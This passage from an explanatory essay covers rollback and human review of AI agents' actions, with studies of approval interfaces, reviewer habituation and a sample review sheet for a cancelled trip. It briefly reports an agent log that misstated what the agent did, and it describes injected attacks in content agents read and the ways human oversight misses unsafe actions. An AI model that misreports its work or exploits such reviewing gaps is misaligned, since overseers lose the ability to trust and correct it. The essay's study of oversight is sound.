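4. If the decision is to go back, a model first narrows down the part of the run that caused the problem. It then picks the latest checkpoint at which the cause is absent.
5. The runtime restores that checkpoint. A separate memory keeps what the agent has learned from the failed attempt.

Suppose an agent deletes a configuration file at step 4 and runs into errors at step 9. Going back to step 6 would leave the file missing, and going back to step 1 would discard useful work. The model should choose the checkpoint saved just before step 4. If it chooses badly, the agent loses progress or hits the same error again, but the runtime still restores a state that existed, whereas a badly written undo can leave the system in a state it was never in before.

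Yu and colleagues report that their method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with. Their design assumes that the runtime can save and restore the whole environment, but a real airline does not allow that.

This affects what the agent should remember after a rollback. Yu and colleagues keep facts about the abandoned attempt as history, and the agent has to check them again before relying on them. For example, "the file is missing" is no longer true once the runtime has restored the configuration file, but if the agent booked a flight during the same attempt, "the flight is booked" remains true until somebody cancels it. The runtime therefore has to report to the restored agent which effects it has reversed and which remain.

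## Human review before and after an undo

A person can review an agent's work before it acts, before it runs an undo step, and after the undo has finished. In the trip example, the traveller could approve the hotel booking, later approve its cancellation, and then check that the reservation was cancelled and the money refunded.

Only a review before the original action can stop something irreversible, such as an email to a client, but the reviewer has to spot the problem before anything has gone wrong. A reviewer who checks the undo before it runs already knows there is a problem, and can catch an error such as a wrong booking reference that would cancel a colleague's room. There may be little time for this check, though, for example when a flight is fully refundable only until midnight. A review after the undo can reveal that it failed, but comes too late to prevent any harm the undo has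 done.

### The argument for checking afterwards

Patil and colleagues, who built GoEx, want to move most human review to after the action. They call this post-facto validation and argue for it roughly as follows:

1. People now check a model's code or proposed action before it runs, and code is notoriously hard to understand.
2. In many cases, it is much easier to judge what an action did than to judge the action in advance.
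3. If the person doesn't like the result, an undo can reverse it.
4. Where no undo exists, limits on the agent's access can keep the damage tolerable. A user might let an agent order pizza, at the risk of a wrong address, but keep it away from the bank account.

The agent can therefore act first, and the person only has to judge the results.

The second premise is often right. A shop manager who can't read SQL can still see that 300 customers have become inactive. But the manager can only judge effects that are visible at the time. If a database trigger has also cancelled those customers' newsletters, the manager won't see that in the customer table, and may first learn of it from a complaint a month later. By then the shop may have deleted the old values, and some customers may have signed up again. Patil and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties, noting that users often see only the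 later effects of a model's actions and that a system may build on a mistake before anyone notices it.

The third premise depends on a working undo. GoEx does not guarantee one, and generated undos often failed in the EvoUndo experiments, so a manager may judge the result correctly and still be unable to change it. Access limits help only if somebody has recognised the risk in advance, so they offer no protection when everyone wrongly believes that an action is reversible.

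Patil and colleagues also concede that some work is better judged by its process. They write that tasting a cake is probably better than checking the recipe, but that it might be better to check how somebody produced an audit report. An undo can be more like the audit report. After the shop's faulty undo, the manager might not notice the 40 reopened accounts among 300 active customers, but anyone who knew about the closed accounts could see the mistake in the code.

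### How well people judge results

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check finished work. They had 36 people each use a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

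The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, depending on the defect, so the overall rate would differ with other defects.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but only 35 cases included a targeted check that produced evidence that could expose the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would show this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. Similarly, a person checking the shop's undo needs to look up a customer who was already inactive before the agent's update.

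How an interface presents an agent's work also affects which errors people notice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that browses the web. In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three displays. They caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a summary linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions.

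This gives some support to Patil and colleagues' preference for outcomes, because the flowchart focused most on the process and the list most on the result. Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. However, each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the agent's full record. Participants did not judge answers meaningfully better with the new interface, getting 77 percent right compared with 73 percent with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. A clearer explanation of an undo could likewise make reviewers more confident when they approve a wrong one, without making their judgments meaningfully more accurate.

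### How often an agent would ask

Reviewing every action in advance takes a lot of human attention. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how much by replaying recorded runs of an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older language model. Their program requested approval for any call it did not class as harmless or exactly restorable, and whenever an agent that had already read data tried to send something to a destination not on an approved list.

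| Rule for requesting approval | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi's program | 1,904 | 1.57 |
| A simple rule based on reading and writing | 1,895 | 1.57 |
| A rule for high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 0.90 |

The more detailed classification therefore did not reduce interruptions. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have needed no approval. Saving copies of files beforehand eliminated just one approval request.

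The program did better at catching attacks. In 29 other runs, an attack planted in material the agent read had succeeded, and the researchers could link it to a particular action. The program would have requested approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule and nine for the high-severity rule. Its advantage over the simple rule came entirely from treating web pages the agent had read as a possible source of risk.

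These figures count requests and don't measure whether reviewers would make good decisions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed existing runs, so no reviewer saw or decided on any request. The replay also continued after each request, whereas a real refusal might have changed the rest of the run.

### What reviewers do with the requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests approval decisions. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and then requests permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

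The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
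| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the volunteers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best interface. The difference between the last two interfaces may be due to chance. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, the volunteers approved seven of 30 with each of these interfaces. This matters for undo steps because the right order for cancelling a trip also depends on how its bookings are connected.

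Good review also takes time. At the rate in the replay, a travel company's agent that handled 200 runs a day would make about 314 requests, and a reviewer spending 33 seconds on each would need nearly three hours a day. Using the short description would halve that time, but the volunteers who used it approved more than half of the unsafe requests. These times come from different tasks, so the estimate is rough.

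Unsafe requests are presumably much rarer in real work than in this experiment, and people may pay less attention when nearly every request is fine. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such a decline among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Across 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in earlier reviews to 36.8 percent in later ones. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

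Over roughly the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If that code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments may have been reasonable.

Developers who carefully review generated code don't always review an agent's actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without close review. Among the others, the figure was 67 percent. Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice approved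 actions without close review more often than those who knew of none. The data are self-reported and can't show what caused these patterns.

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that missing or poorly informed user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not give the user enough information to decide properly, for example because it showed a short command that would run a long script.

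None of these studies had people review undo steps that a model had proposed. A reviewer might be more careful with an undo, knowing that something has already gone wrong, or less careful because a deadline is close. The studies do give reasons to send reviewers few requests, show them the facts behind each one, and avoid relying on the model's own explanation.

### A review sheet for the cancelled trip

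A review sheet can put these ideas into practice. Four of its features come from Hossain and colleagues. They recommend showing the user's original instructions, the exact call that will run, its combined effect with earlier steps, and the evidence for each claim. The example below is untested. It assumes that the traveller has written, "No car, so cancel the whole trip," and begins with the combined effect:

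*Approval will cancel the room and then the flight. The traveller should get back $740 of $780. The colleague's room and the traveller's flight next month will stay booked.*

| Item | First step, the hotel | Second step, the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Original call and receipt | book_hotel, three nights, $360, returned HT-58301 | book_flight, $420, returned FL-7Q2K |
| Proposed tool and parameters | cancel_hotel, reference HT-58301 | cancel_flight, reference FL-7Q2K |
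| Source of the reference | The hotel's reply to the booking | The airline's reply to the booking |
| State saved before the booking | One room on the account, HT-58344, a colleague's | One flight on the account, FL-3D9M, next month |
| Changes by others since | None in the hotel's records at 7:55 pm | Unknown, because the airline's records show no history |
| Test result | Worked in the hotel's test service, which charges no fees | Not tested |
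| What will remain | A $40 fee, and a charge and a refund on the card statement | A charge and a refund on the card statement |
| If the undo fails | Keep the flight, query the hotel, and call the traveller by 11 pm if it is still unresolved | Query the airline, and phone it before midnight if the booking is still active |

Software should fill in the sheet from the log and the companies' records, not from the agent's own account. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the agent had added only two. If a parameter changes after approval, the software should request approval again, because the person approved a different call.

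The word "unknown" in the flight column is useful because the traveller may have moved the flight to another date after the agent booked it, in which case cancelling it would be a mistake. Leaving the space blank, or writing "none" because the agent had found nothing, would hide that possibility. The reviewer can ask the traveller whether the flight was moved.

Reviewers should be similarly careful with the test result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), which draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes shortcuts that include treating test results as a guarantee that code is correct. A model that writes both an undo and its test can make the same mistake in each, so the sheet should also show who wrote the test and what it covered.

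Before an undo in a database or a file, the reviewer also needs a comparison of the current values with those the undo will write. For the shop, the comparison should include some customers who were already inactive. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected such comparisons when reviewing code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, although the comparisons may not be the reason.

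The person who checks the result can use the same sheet. The hotel's records should show HT-58301 as cancelled and HT-58344 as still booked. The refund may take days to appear on the card statement, so somebody has to check again later. The undo is unfinished until the refund appears, even if the hotel has confirmed the cancellation.

### Which undo steps need a person

If one run in 50 needed a rollback, the travel company's 200 daily runs would produce four review sheets. At ten minutes each, they would take 40 minutes, much less than reviewing all 314 requests for the original actions. A builder could therefore afford a careful review of every rollback, but some undo steps are safe enough to run without one:

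| Undo step | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Restoring a private file from a saved copy that nobody has changed since the agent's edit | Software, which then notifies the user |
| Cancelling a booking with the reference and terms the company supplied, at a cost the user has approved in advance | Software |
| Repeating a cancellation under the same valid idempotency key | Software |
| Restoring data that somebody else has changed since | A person |
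| Using a reference or an amount that the model inferred | A person |
| Running undo code that nobody has tested from varied starting states | A person |
| Deleting data without a copy, or sending a message to outsiders | A person |
| Continuing after an undo has failed or its outcome remains unknown | A person |

The first two rows apply the policies that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for restorable and compensable actions. These policies also suit an undo step, because it is itself an action and can do damage. A program must check the conditions, since a model that has picked the wrong reference may also incorrectly give the hotel as its source.

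Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest letting software decide the cases it can and sending people the cases where evidence is missing. In their tests with two small models, a program that blocked violations and unclear cases reduced completed unsafe actions from 52 to six and from 58 to seven, each out of 120 runs. But blocking unclear cases also stopped some legitimate work. When the program had only incomplete records, the share of harmless tasks that agents finished fell to 76.7 percent.

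A long rollback may need a review partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a method for choosing when an agent should pause for confirmation. In a test with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, pausing at selected points cut completion time by 13.54 percent compared with confirming only at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. For the trip, a natural point to pause is after the hotel replies and before the agent cancels the flight. If the hotel refuses to cancel, the traveller can still keep both bookings and take a train instead of a car.

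But a person may not answer in time. In the GitHub study, the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the reviewers' earlier work to 13.5 hours in their later work. Code reviews are usually less urgent than a refund, but a wait of 3.9 hours from 8 pm would leave the agent only six minutes to cancel the flight before midnight. So the builder has to decide in advance what the agent does if nobody answers. For example, when booking the trip, the traveller could give the agent permission to cancel the flight at 11:30 pm even if the hotel has not replied and might add a surcharge for the room.
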